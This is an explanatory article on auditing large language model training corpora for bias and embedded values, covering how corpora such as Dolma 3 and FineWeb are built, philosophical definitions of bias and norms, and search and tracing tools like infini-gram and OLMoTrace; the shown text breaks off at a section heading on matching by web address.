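# Auditing AI Training Data for Bias and Embedded Values

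## Training corpora and what an audit of one involves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of documents assembled by its developers. Most of these are web pages, and the rest include scientific papers, books, encyclopedias and computer code. A corpus audit systematically examines the documents against a stated question or standard. The question may be uncontroversial, such as how much of the text is in Portuguese, or contentious, such as whether the text favours one political camp or portrays one religion more harshly than another. People ask the contentious questions because they worry that a model trained on slanted text will repeat the slant to everyone who uses it.

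### Tokens, documents and stages of training

A document may be a web page, a research paper or a file of code. Before training, software called a tokenizer cuts every document into tokens, the units the model processes. Common words usually become one token each and rarer words become several, so an English token averages about three quarters of a word.

Developers state the size of a corpus in tokens, though the figure depends on the tokenizer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, count 5.93 trillion tokens in their main training mixture, Dolma 3 Mix. *SwaFlow* (2026), a later study that reused the mixture with a different tokenizer, arrives at 6.35 trillion. (It also skipped one step for removing repeated text, but that step touches only 1.63% of the bytes in the web portion.)

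In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage from the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the model picks up grammar and, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) write in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a broad base of knowledge about the world. Post-training then uses smaller, more deliberately chosen data to shape how the model answers people. In this stage, Olmo 3 imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, then practised on tasks where good results earned a reward.

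Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the total, with another 150 billion tokens for specialised training between the two stages. An auditor who examines only the pretraining text covers nearly all the data but misses what the developers chose to shape the model's answers.

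### From web crawl to training mixture

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers. Developers then go through a long process of discarding text before they train a model, and Olmo 3 documents this process in unusual detail.

Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024. Software extracted the readable text of 252.6 billion documents from the page code. They then applied filters, which are rules or classifiers (models that assign each document a label) used to remove documents before training. These filters removed pages from listed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language detector did not classify as English. This left 38.8 billion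 documents, a cut of 84.6%.

The next step, deduplication, removed repeated text. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained after the earlier steps. A looser comparison, which catches pages that differ only in a header or footer, removed 23% of the rest, and a last pass cut long repeated passages out of individual documents. This left 9.7 billion web documents.

Ettinger and colleagues still had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and gave each page a quality score. They then trained many tiny models on different blends of topics and sources, tested them, and used the results to predict which blend would score best. For web text, the best blend heavily favoured science, mathematics and software. Pages with high quality scores could appear in the mixture up to seven times, while pages with low scores might be left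 out. In the finished mixture, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The mixture includes roughly one in eighty of the original web documents.

Other teams have handled the same steps differently. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open corpus, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once cut this to 4 trillion, but models trained on the result barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the data that was kept was worse than the nine tenths that were removed, with more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens, and further filters reduced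 the corpus to 15 trillion. As a result, an article that stayed online for years can appear dozens of times in FineWeb, whereas the Olmo 3 procedure would have kept one copy before deciding whether to repeat it.

An auditor therefore has to define "the corpus" before measuring it. Ettinger and colleagues released both the cleaned pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and the mixture they drew from it. Code grows from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mixture, while web text shrinks from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion. The model learned from the mixture, so a percentage measured in the pool may not hold for its training data.

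### How large the corpora are

FineWeb and Dolma 3 consist largely of web pages whose authors never licensed them for reuse. Two other collections are limited to text in the public domain or under open licences: the Common Pile of Kandpal and colleagues, and the multilingual collection that Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Common Corpus*.

| Open corpus | Size | Main contents |
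|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | English web pages |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | 9.31 trillion tokens in the pool, 5.93 trillion in the mixture | English web pages, academic PDFs, code |
| Common Corpus (2025) | 2.0 trillion tokens | Government, cultural, scientific and web text in many languages, and code |
| Common Pile v0.1 (2025) | 8 terabytes, about 1 trillion tokens by the count of Langlais and colleagues | 30 sources, including papers, books, patents and code |

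Companies often train on more than this. Langlais and colleagues report a range of 14 to 36 trillion tokens for models including DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on 300 billion.

At three quarters of a word per token, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 375,000 years to read them all, and a thousand such readers would need 375 years. Even Olmo 3's post-training data, the smaller part of its corpus, would take one reader more than a thousand years. Any audit of such a corpus has to rely on software, samples, or both.

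An audit also needs access to the text. Anyone can download the four corpora in the table, but the developers of the best-known models mostly publish nothing comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 companies on five points about the data behind their flagship models: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it. Eight companies scored nothing on all five: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which let the public download their finished models, disclosed only the size of the data. IBM met all five criteria, so companies that withhold this information are to some extent choosing to do so.

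Those grades are for the flagship models of 2025. Some newer models are partial exceptions. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for example, lists several datasets that the company has released, including 173 billion tokens of code. However, an auditor who has only part of the data cannot determine what share of the whole has a given property.

### Inventory, measurement and verdict

"Audit" can refer to three tasks that require different evidence. The first, an inventory, records where the documents came from and how much each source contributed. The breakdown of Dolma 3 Mix into web pages, PDFs and code is an example. A developer who kept good records can produce an almost exact inventory.

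A measurement quantifies something in the documents themselves, such as the share that mention a religion or take a side on abortion. It can reveal problems that an inventory, such as a list of the languages a corpus supposedly covers, does not show. Kreutzer and colleagues examined multilingual web corpora in 2022 and, as Langlais and colleagues recount, found that less than half of the text was usable in many of them and that fifteen had no usable text.

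A verdict that a corpus is or is not biased compares a measurement with a standard. Penedo and colleagues, for example, checked the text of the FineWeb corpus for words about gender, religion and age, and reported that words such as "man" and "christian" were over-represented. They also found religious words tied to intimacy, in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles". Whether "christian" is over-represented depends on the standard, which could be equal mention of every religion, the make-up of the world's population, or the make-up of the English-speaking public. The same count could be too high by one standard and about right by another, and counting more carefully would not settle which to use. The team had already made part of that choice by looking only at groups that English-speaking countries recognise as sensitive or protected.

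Documentation is an account of the data, usually written by the people who made it, whereas a corpus audit examines the data itself. The two often go together. Islam and Zaman (2026) call their study, *What Carries Forward?*, an audit, but they checked the official reports on 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria, without inspecting any corpus. Of the 27 releases with downloadable models but limited access to the development materials, 23 stated the size of the training data and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject area. Only three of the 14 more fully open releases gave one. Even a corpus that is open to inspection can therefore be poorly described, and developers can publish a long report on a corpus that no outsider will ever see.

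Filtering removes documents from a corpus, whereas auditing only measures them, even when both use the same tools. Penedo and colleagues had a language model score 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate those scores, and ran it over the whole of FineWeb. The classifier's scores were a measurement of FineWeb, but the team then used them as a filter, keeping only the pages that scored 3 or higher. They released the result as a new corpus, FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Anyone who audits FineWeb-Edu alone will see none of the pages that were removed.

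### How the demand for audits arose

The call for better records came before trillion-token corpora. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions: why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The idea came from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. The proposal assumes that the makers know what their dataset contains, which is reasonable for a few thousand labelled photographs but much less so for text they downloaded in bulk and never read.

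*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, addressed that difficulty. It warned of "documentation debt", in which datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. It recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more data than the budget could cover. Developers built larger datasets instead. The claim that documentation cannot come afterwards is now harder to defend, because classifiers can label billions of documents by topic, as they did for Dolma 3, although with errors that a careful human reader might avoid. Documentation is still lacking, however. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within the same model families and found that disclosure scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven.

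Also in 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues carried out the first audit of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers had built from a single Common Crawl snapshot and which many developers were using. Penedo and colleagues count 172 billion tokens in C4, which is tiny by present standards but would still take one person more than 4,000 working years to read. Dodge and colleagues found text from unexpected sources, including patents and US military websites, and passages from tests that researchers use to evaluate models. They also examined what the makers of C4 had removed, and found that the filtering, which included a blocklist of words, had excluded a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities.

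Their study showed that outsiders could learn a great deal about a corpus too large to read, provided they could obtain it. It did not settle the harder questions of whether anyone can measure bias or values across trillions of tokens accurately enough to rely on the result, or whether a slant in the text survives later training and remains in the finished model. It also left open whose standard an auditor should use when cultures and political camps disagree about what counts as a slant.

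## What "bias" and "embedded values" mean in a body of text

The word "bias" originally had a neutral meaning. It comes from the Old French for a slant, and English speakers used it in the game of bowls for the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve (Ghosh and Wilson, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, 2025). Statisticians later used it for the gap between an estimate and the true value. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave it a moral meaning in computing, defining a biased system as one that "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. Someone who reports that a corpus is biased could mean any of these things, and each calls for different evidence.

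### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness", which covers most of these uses. A referee whose calls favour the home team departs from a norm of impartiality, and a weighted coin departs from the standard of a fair one. A referee who makes random mistakes against both teams is incompetent but not biased. In *Bias*, a review of the book, Kishore (2024) adds that a bias has a direction, for or against something.

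Kelly means genuine norms, such as the duty to respect people or to believe what the evidence supports, rather than conventions or statistical averages. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias more broadly as "deviation from a standard", which may be statistical, moral or legal. Training data collected only in Pittsburgh may suit a self-driving car that will never leave the city, yet be badly biased for one that will drive all over the United States. This broader definition works better for corpora because an auditor can report a mismatch with census figures before deciding whether anybody has done wrong.

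When the norm is a number, the bias is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the share of something in the corpus and *q* is the share the norm sets. An auditor finds *p* by counting but has to choose a norm to get *q*, so the same *p* can give a large bias, a small one or none, depending on the norm chosen.

Kelly's definition includes some systematic errors that are hardly biases. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) mentions a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A more critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Bias*, describes a basketball referee who misapplies the same rule to both teams every time. Similarly, software that garbles every mathematical formula in a corpus introduces a systematic error without favouring anybody. Kelly answers that he wanted to capture what is theoretically important in the idea, even if his definition does not fit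 every use of the word. He also observes that typical biases break the rule of treating like cases alike. That observation is useful to an auditor, since a systematic error in a corpus is worth calling a bias when it falls more heavily on one group, place or opinion than on others.

Johnson defends a rival account, in which bias is whatever leads a reasoner to favour one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, people interpret what they see on the assumption that light comes from above, an assumption that is usually right and lets them see depth in a shaded drawing. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines bias mathematically in a similarly neutral way. Let P(*o*) be the probability that a system produces output *o* without taking its input into account, and P(*o*|*a*) the probability given input *a*. Resnik's first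 definition of bias is 1 / D, where D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. A system whose output doesn't depend on its input has a D of zero and therefore infinite bias.

Bias under that formula is not bad in itself, and every system that learns needs some. Resnik concludes that the question is what counts as harmful. He answers this by comparing a system's outputs with those it would give without any information that is "normatively unacceptable to use", such as a person's race in many decisions. Someone has to decide which information is unacceptable, so the definition now depends on a norm, although the original formula did not include one.

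Philosophers still disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker argues against one in *Comments on Kelly* (2025), and Kelly defends it in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). The dispute matters in practice because many readers will take "this corpus is biased" as an accusation, even when the auditor means only that two percentages differ, so it helps to name the norm in the same sentence.

### Statistical, representational and moral norms

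Under a statistical norm, a corpus is biased if it misrepresents the world. The clearest cases involve something with a true value, such as age, because anyone can name the norm and check it. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found that women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. They found the same association in nine language models trained on text from the internet.

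Often more than one fact could serve as the norm. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They looked for mentions of 18 diseases and counted the words for race and gender within a window of 100 words. Among the race terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 37.7% to white people, who make up about 58%. Hansen and colleagues also made a comparison that an auditor might consider more appropriate, with the people who have each disease, and Black people were still over-represented for every disease except hepatitis B.

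These figures do not show that the writers associated illness with Black people. The count may include some uses of "black" as a colour. Hansen and colleagues also point to a "white default", the habit of mentioning a person's race mainly when the person is not white. Only about 8% of the disease mentions had any race term nearby, so part of the bias may come from when writers think race is worth mentioning.

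A representational norm concerns who did the writing. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, point out that some research on "racial bias" concerns what a text expresses, while other research concerns bias against the authors of texts. A corpus could describe Black Americans with complete fairness and contain almost nothing by them. When Dodge and colleagues found that the filters for the C4 corpus had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities, part of the worry was that the corpus had lost those writers. (Researchers also speak of "representational harms", but they usually mean that a system demeans a group or fails to acknowledge it, whoever wrote the text.)

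Under a moral norm, a corpus is biased if it treats people wrongly, for instance by demeaning them or describing them as less than human. Researchers can use census figures to check only part of this kind of bias. As Guilbeault and colleagues note, a stereotype can combine a statistical claim with a judgement that one group is superior to another, and there is no agreed truth to check that judgement against.

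A corpus that satisfies one of these norms may have to violate another. In the RedPajama count, Pacific Islanders made up 0.86% of the race terms near diseases and 0.19% of the US population. To match the population, a developer would have to remove more than three quarters of those mentions. Hansen and colleagues warn that this could make models write about small groups even less, and stress that there is no clear "ideal distribution" for such mentions.

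Danks and London describe a conflict between accuracy and justice. If an algorithm will help to allocate healthcare and the existing allocation is unjust, its developers might deliberately train it on data that shows a fairer one. An auditor applying a statistical norm would call that data biased, but an auditor applying a moral norm might call the accurate data biased instead. Representational and moral norms can also conflict, because a corpus that includes writing from every political movement will include writing from movements that dehumanise people.

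### How often researchers leave the norm unstated

Researchers often don't state in their papers which of these norms they apply. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The motivation was vague or missing in 16% of them, and 32% had no apparent moral concern behind them. Many of that 32% dealt with how well a system performed. Even papers with a clear motivation often did not explain who was harmed, or how. About a fifth of the 146 papers mentioned the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

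Papers have used the term "racial bias" for quite different things. In some, it meant that a system placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In others, it meant that a system rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. A system can have either fault without the other, so two papers that both report "racial bias" may share no findings.

Ghosh and Wilson similarly reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from a period of about ten years starting in 2014, and found that 155 (82%) had no working definition of bias. Of those, 94 appeared in the five years after Blodgett and colleagues asked for one. Nearly 80% of the papers dealt with gender, far more than dealt with race, religion or nationality.

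Neither survey directly measures how people audit corpora, because Blodgett and colleagues left out studies that use language software to measure social bias in text, and Ghosh and Wilson concentrated on what models produce. Corpus auditors face the same temptation, though, because software can return a number for "bias" even when nobody has written down *q*.

### Embedded values at four levels

An embedded value is a judgement of what is good, right or important that a text expresses or that the selection of texts favours. An embedded value is not necessarily a bias. A corpus full of essays praising free speech carries a value, but whether it is biased depends on the norm used to judge it. Values can enter a corpus at four levels, which call for different kinds of evidence and can each be illustrated with immigration.

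The most visible level is a document's explicit claims. For example, a newspaper columnist may argue that a country should admit fewer immigrants. A reader can identify this value from the column alone and record it as a stance, meaning support for or opposition to a stated position.

The second level is how a document frames a matter. A news report may take no position on immigration policy and still call some migrants "illegal". Blodgett and colleagues cite efforts to drop that term from American discussion of immigration as an attempt to make language less dehumanising. People who favour strict enforcement may see the alternative, "undocumented", as a euphemism. To detect framing, an auditor has to compare the writer's words with others the writer could have chosen. The white default is also framing, because it presents one race as needing no comment.

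A third level of bias is what the collection leaves out. A corpus might hold thousands of articles about immigrants and hardly any by them. An auditor can't detect this gap from any single document, and needs outside information about who might have written something and where it would have appeared.

The last level is what the makers selected for. Olmo 3's blend of web topics, for example, favoured science, mathematics and software because its makers chose the blend to raise test scores. The share of political text could fall without anyone thinking it unimportant, because the tests rewarded other things. Ghosh and Wilson cite a study of the hundred most influential machine learning papers, which found that the field prizes performance, efficiency and novelty and gives little or no attention to possible harms. An auditor can infer some of these choices from the finished corpus, but the developers'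 records of what they tried and rejected are much better evidence.

Kelly makes the general point that a whole can be biased even if its parts are not, and that biased parts can balance out. If every article about immigration in a collection is a careful report on crime, each may be accurate and neutral while the collection gives a lopsided picture of immigrants. By contrast, a collection of fierce partisan essays may be evenly divided between opposing sides. Averaging scores for individual documents therefore does not measure the values of a corpus.

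### An accurate record of nursing

Some of the hardest cases for these definitions are factually accurate corpora. For example, a corpus in which 87% of the nurses are women would closely match the United States workforce. Women made up 87.3% of registered nurses there in 2025, and 47.1% of all employed people, according to official statistics quoted in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a study of AI-generated images. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide share of nurses who are women at 85%, as reported in The Week's *International Nurses Day* (2025).

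| Norm | Share of women it calls for | Bias of the imagined corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses in the US, 2025 | 87.3% | −0.3 points |
| Nurses worldwide | 85% | +2 points |
| Equal mention of women and men | 50% | +37 points |
| All employed people in the US, 2025 | 47.1% | +39.9 points |

The same corpus, unchanged between the rows, describes nursing almost perfectly and working people in general very inaccurately. Choosing the top row still leaves other decisions, such as which official category to match to each occupation. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares models' assumptions about 15 occupations with the same US statistics. It matches "scientist" to the official category of life, physical and social science occupations, which also includes psychologists and science technicians. A narrower category could give a different *q*.

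Resnik uses the example of nurses to explain why relying on an accurate statement can still be morally wrong. He gives three true statements: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition, while the second and third happen to be true. Relying on the second does no harm, but a party guest who assumed that a woman was more likely to be a nurse than the man beside her would be behaving badly. In Resnik's view, pretraining gives a model no way to distinguish the three statements, because it presents them all as patterns of word co-occurrence.

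This affects how an auditor interprets the 87%. One sentence may report that most nurses are women, another that a nurse should wash "her" hands, and a third that nursing is women's work. A simple count of neighbouring words would treat them alike because all three link nurses with women, but only the third asserts a value about who should do the job. Even the first can cause trouble if a model exaggerates it. Hansen and colleagues give the example of lupus, which is much more common in women. A system could turn that fact into the false claim that only women have it.

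A person may also object to the uneven split itself, and hold that discrimination or low pay explains why so few men become nurses. Danks and London note that people often treat such a split as evidence of injustice, but they argue that showing injustice also requires a moral standard and further facts about the causes. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that morally important bias can result from statistical bias. An auditor can establish that the corpus reports the split correctly, but counting more documents will not settle whether the split is unjust, because that is a question about nursing.

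### Quoted propaganda and reclaimed slurs

A history of Nazi Germany may quote a full page of antisemitic propaganda in order to explain and condemn it. Software that labels one passage at a time would correctly mark the page as hateful, but that label would be wrong for the book as a whole, because the historian quotes the claims without asserting them. An auditor should record both the stance of the quotation and the stance of the document around it, since a model in pretraining learns to predict the quoted words as well as the historian's. Removing the book would create an omission, leaving the corpus with less information about how the persecution worked.

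Slurs raise a related difficulty because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly or defiant name within the group. A list of banned words cannot separate the two uses, and it is often unclear who wrote a web page. Human readers are not fully reliable either. Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people to judge whether tweets were offensive. People who were first told about possible differences in dialect were significantly less likely to call tweets with features of African-American English offensive. The experiment was about dialect rather than slurs, but it shows how much a label can depend on what the reader knows about the speaker. If developers delete every document that contains a slur, they may remove both the abuse and the writing of the people who suffered it.

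### The mirror corpus

Suppose someone could collect everything that anyone has ever written. This imaginary "mirror corpus" would avoid the most obvious charge against a real corpus, that its makers picked the texts they liked. It would also meet Resnik's standard for a good language model, which is how closely the model approximates the real distribution of human text, because the mirror corpus would be that distribution.

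The corpus would still be biased by other norms. Most people who ever lived could not write, so their opinions survive only where someone else recorded them. A newspaper columnist might contribute thousands of documents while a farmer of the same period contributed none. People with money, schooling and access to publishers would be heavily over-represented, and so would the values common among them. The corpus would also record the world imperfectly, because writers leave out what they take for granted, as the white default illustrates.

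On Kelly's account, an unbiased process can produce a biased outcome. A reviewer of the book for Public Discourse (2023) imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his own philosophical work and getting one that greatly exaggerates its importance. Similarly, the collector of the mirror corpus could be impartial and still assemble a collection that misrepresents humanity.

The collector could try to correct this by giving rare voices more weight, so that each person or each group counted equally. The corpus would then depart from the written record, and the collector would have to decide which groups to count and whether the dead count as much as the living. Extra weight also cannot supply documents that nobody wrote. Fidelity to what people have written is only one norm for a corpus. Developers sometimes appeal to it when they defend a web corpus by saying that it merely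 reflects what is out there, but even if that were true of a real corpus, it would not show that the corpus meets any other norm.

### Whether an audit can be free of values

These cases support a general argument that no bias audit can be free of values:

1. An audit for bias reports systematic departures from a norm.
2. A large corpus will depart from some norms and satisfy others.
3. Nothing in the documents settles which norm to apply.
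4. Someone therefore has to choose the norm, by judging which facts, groups or harms matter.
5. A judgement about what matters is a value judgement.
6. So every bias audit rests on at least one value judgement.

The first premise is the definition of bias, and the table on nursing illustrates the second. The mirror corpus makes the third hard to deny, because even a complete record leaves the choice open. A critic is more likely to attack the fourth, on the grounds that an auditor could apply a norm prescribed by a client or a law and so make no judgement. The client or the legislature would then be making the value judgement instead. Blodgett and colleagues conclude something similar about language systems, calling the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process".

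*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) shows what can go wrong when nobody notices the choice of what to predict. US health systems used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost, and its designers treated cost as a stand-in for need. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a measure closer to need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost could have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an audit makes a political choice about the target look like a technical result.

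The argument does not make every verdict arbitrary, because some value judgements have very good reasons behind them and almost universal support. A strong reply to it is that counting stances is descriptive even if choosing what to count is not. Suppose an auditor finds that 40% of the documents about the death penalty in a corpus oppose it, 30% support it and the rest take no side. The choice to ask about the death penalty instead of, say, animal welfare reflects a view of what matters, and lists of the groups and topics worth checking differ between countries. But the percentages are correct or incorrect whatever anyone thinks of the death penalty, and a supporter and an opponent could each check them and agree.

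A sceptic can answer that values enter the labels too. Someone must decide whether a report that calls an execution "state killing" has taken a side, and the experiment with tweets suggests that instructions can change how readers judge a text. Auditors can limit this problem by publishing their rules, having people with opposing views apply them, and repeating the count under different rules. If the count hardly changes, the disputed cases did not matter much. This works better for a label like "supports the death penalty", which has a fairly clear meaning even to people who detest the position, than for "hateful" or "toxic", which already contain a judgement about the text.

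The reply therefore works for measurements, but the argument still applies to verdicts. A statement that includes its norm can be entirely factual, as when Hansen and colleagues compare the share of race terms with the share of the population. An auditor who calls a corpus "slanted" or "balanced" without stating the norm implies that the count alone showed it. "Balanced" usually means equal numbers on each side, which is itself a norm. A corpus with as many documents against vaccination as for it would be balanced in that sense but would badly misrepresent medical opinion.

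## Searching and labelling every document

Once an auditor has decided what to count, software can look for it in every document of an open corpus. The auditor can use a search index to find particular words and phrases, a list of web addresses to find documents from particular publishers, and a classifier to label documents by their content. Searching takes little computing power but depends on exact wording. A classifier can detect attitudes, but it takes more computing power and its mistakes are harder to notice.

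### How a search index works

Search tools build an index of the corpus in advance, because reading through trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow. The index is usually one of two kinds.

An inverted index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. To find documents that mention both "nurse" and "she", a search program keeps the documents that appear on both words' lists. Elasticsearch, which is widely used, works this way.

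A suffix array instead sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically, according to the text that starts there. Here is the result for a corpus of nine words, "the nurse thanked the doctor and the nurse left":

| Row | Position in the corpus | Text starting at that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the nurse left |
| 2 | 5 | doctor and the nurse left |
| 3 | 9 | left |
| 4 | 8 | nurse left |
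| 5 | 2 | nurse thanked the doctor... |
| 6 | 3 | thanked the doctor... |
| 7 | 4 | the doctor and... |
| 8 | 7 | the nurse left |
| 9 | 1 | the nurse thanked... |

The suffix array is the middle column. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the software only has to find the first and last of those rows. "The nurse" fills rows 8 and 9, so it occurs twice. The software finds these rows by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a name in a telephone directory. A list of 1.4 trillion rows takes about 41 halvings, and doubling the corpus adds only one more.

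*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens by the paper's count, filled 10 terabytes and took one machine about two days to build. Counting the occurrences of a phrase of any length then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. An index of the same design for FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would need about 105 terabytes, which a university could easily afford.

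### What word counts reveal

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) combined searching with counting and applied sixteen kinds of analysis to ten corpora. Some counts were simple, such as the number of documents from each website, but finding duplicates by comparing every document in C4 with every other would have meant holding more than 800 gigabytes of text in memory at once. The software instead converted each document into a short code and looked for matching codes. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. The team also found test questions, as Dodge and colleagues had in C4, along with millions of email addresses and telephone numbers.

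Running the full set of analyses on C4 took about 47 hours and $443 of rented computer time, not counting the search index. If the price rose in proportion to the number of tokens, the same work on FineWeb would cost roughly $43,000.

Abusive language was harder to count than duplicates. Elazar and colleagues measured it with a list of offensive terms and with a classifier, and counted a document as toxic if either method flagged anything in it. In C4, the list flagged 0.01% of documents and the classifier flagged 5.75%. C4's makers had already filtered it with a blocklist, so a similar list was bound to find little. In peS2o, a collection of academic papers, the list flagged 17.0% of documents, the highest share in any of the ten corpora, and the classifier flagged 9.56%. Papers are long, so each has more chances to contain a listed word, and some presumably discuss abusive language without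 using it against anyone.

*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search that had the same problem. The team used Elasticsearch to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a family of open Swiss language models. The work took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the models. A list of slurs and other harmful terms matched about 1.25 billion English documents, but the most common matches were general words, many of them related to sex. In other languages, they included the words for "killing" and "dying". The team notes that removing every document with such words would badly damage the models.

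A separate list of obscene words had 203 million matches for French and 15 million for German. Three words, "con", "péter" and "bitte", accounted for most of the French matches. But "con" is also Spanish and Italian for "with", and "bitte" is German for "please". The index ignores accents and capital letters, so "péter" also matches the name Peter. If the French search included pages in other languages, these false matches could explain much of the difference.

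### Matching a model's answer to its training text

An auditor can also begin with something a model has written and look for its wording in the training data. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built on the infini-gram index, does this for the OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. For the largest of them it covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It works in five steps:

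1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each remaining passage.
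4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the model's answer.

In the first step, OLMoTrace does one lookup for each starting point in the answer, using all the text from there to the end. The whole text almost never occurs in the corpus, but its place in the sorted list would be next to the entries that share the most opening words with it, so one lookup is enough to find the longest match from that starting point. Looking up every possible passage would be very slow, because an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, has more than 105,000 of them. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most language models.

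OLMoTrace finds only verbatim matches, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer. Exact wording is a reasonable guide to where a model picked up a stock phrase or a sentence about the Space Needle, one of the team's examples, but it is much less useful for tracing values. "Women make better nurses" and "nursing suits women" express similar views without sharing even a two-word phrase, and a model could absorb an attitude from thousands of documents without copying any of them.

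*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) partly overcomes this limit by letting a search substitute, insert or drop words. The method represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts. For the query "olympics gold medal", the software finds words similar to "olympics" and discards any that the corpus doesn't contain. It then extends the remaining candidates with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that never occur, and does the same for "medal". Without this pruning, the number of candidates would multiply with every word. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds, using an index of 21.6 terabytes.

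A looser search finds more variants of a phrase but can mix up opposing opinions. "Bronze medals" has a similarity score of about 0.62 against "gold medal", where 1 is a perfect match. Opposites tend to appear in similar contexts, so a search for the claim that a country should "admit" refugees might also return documents saying it should "reject" them.

### Matching by web address

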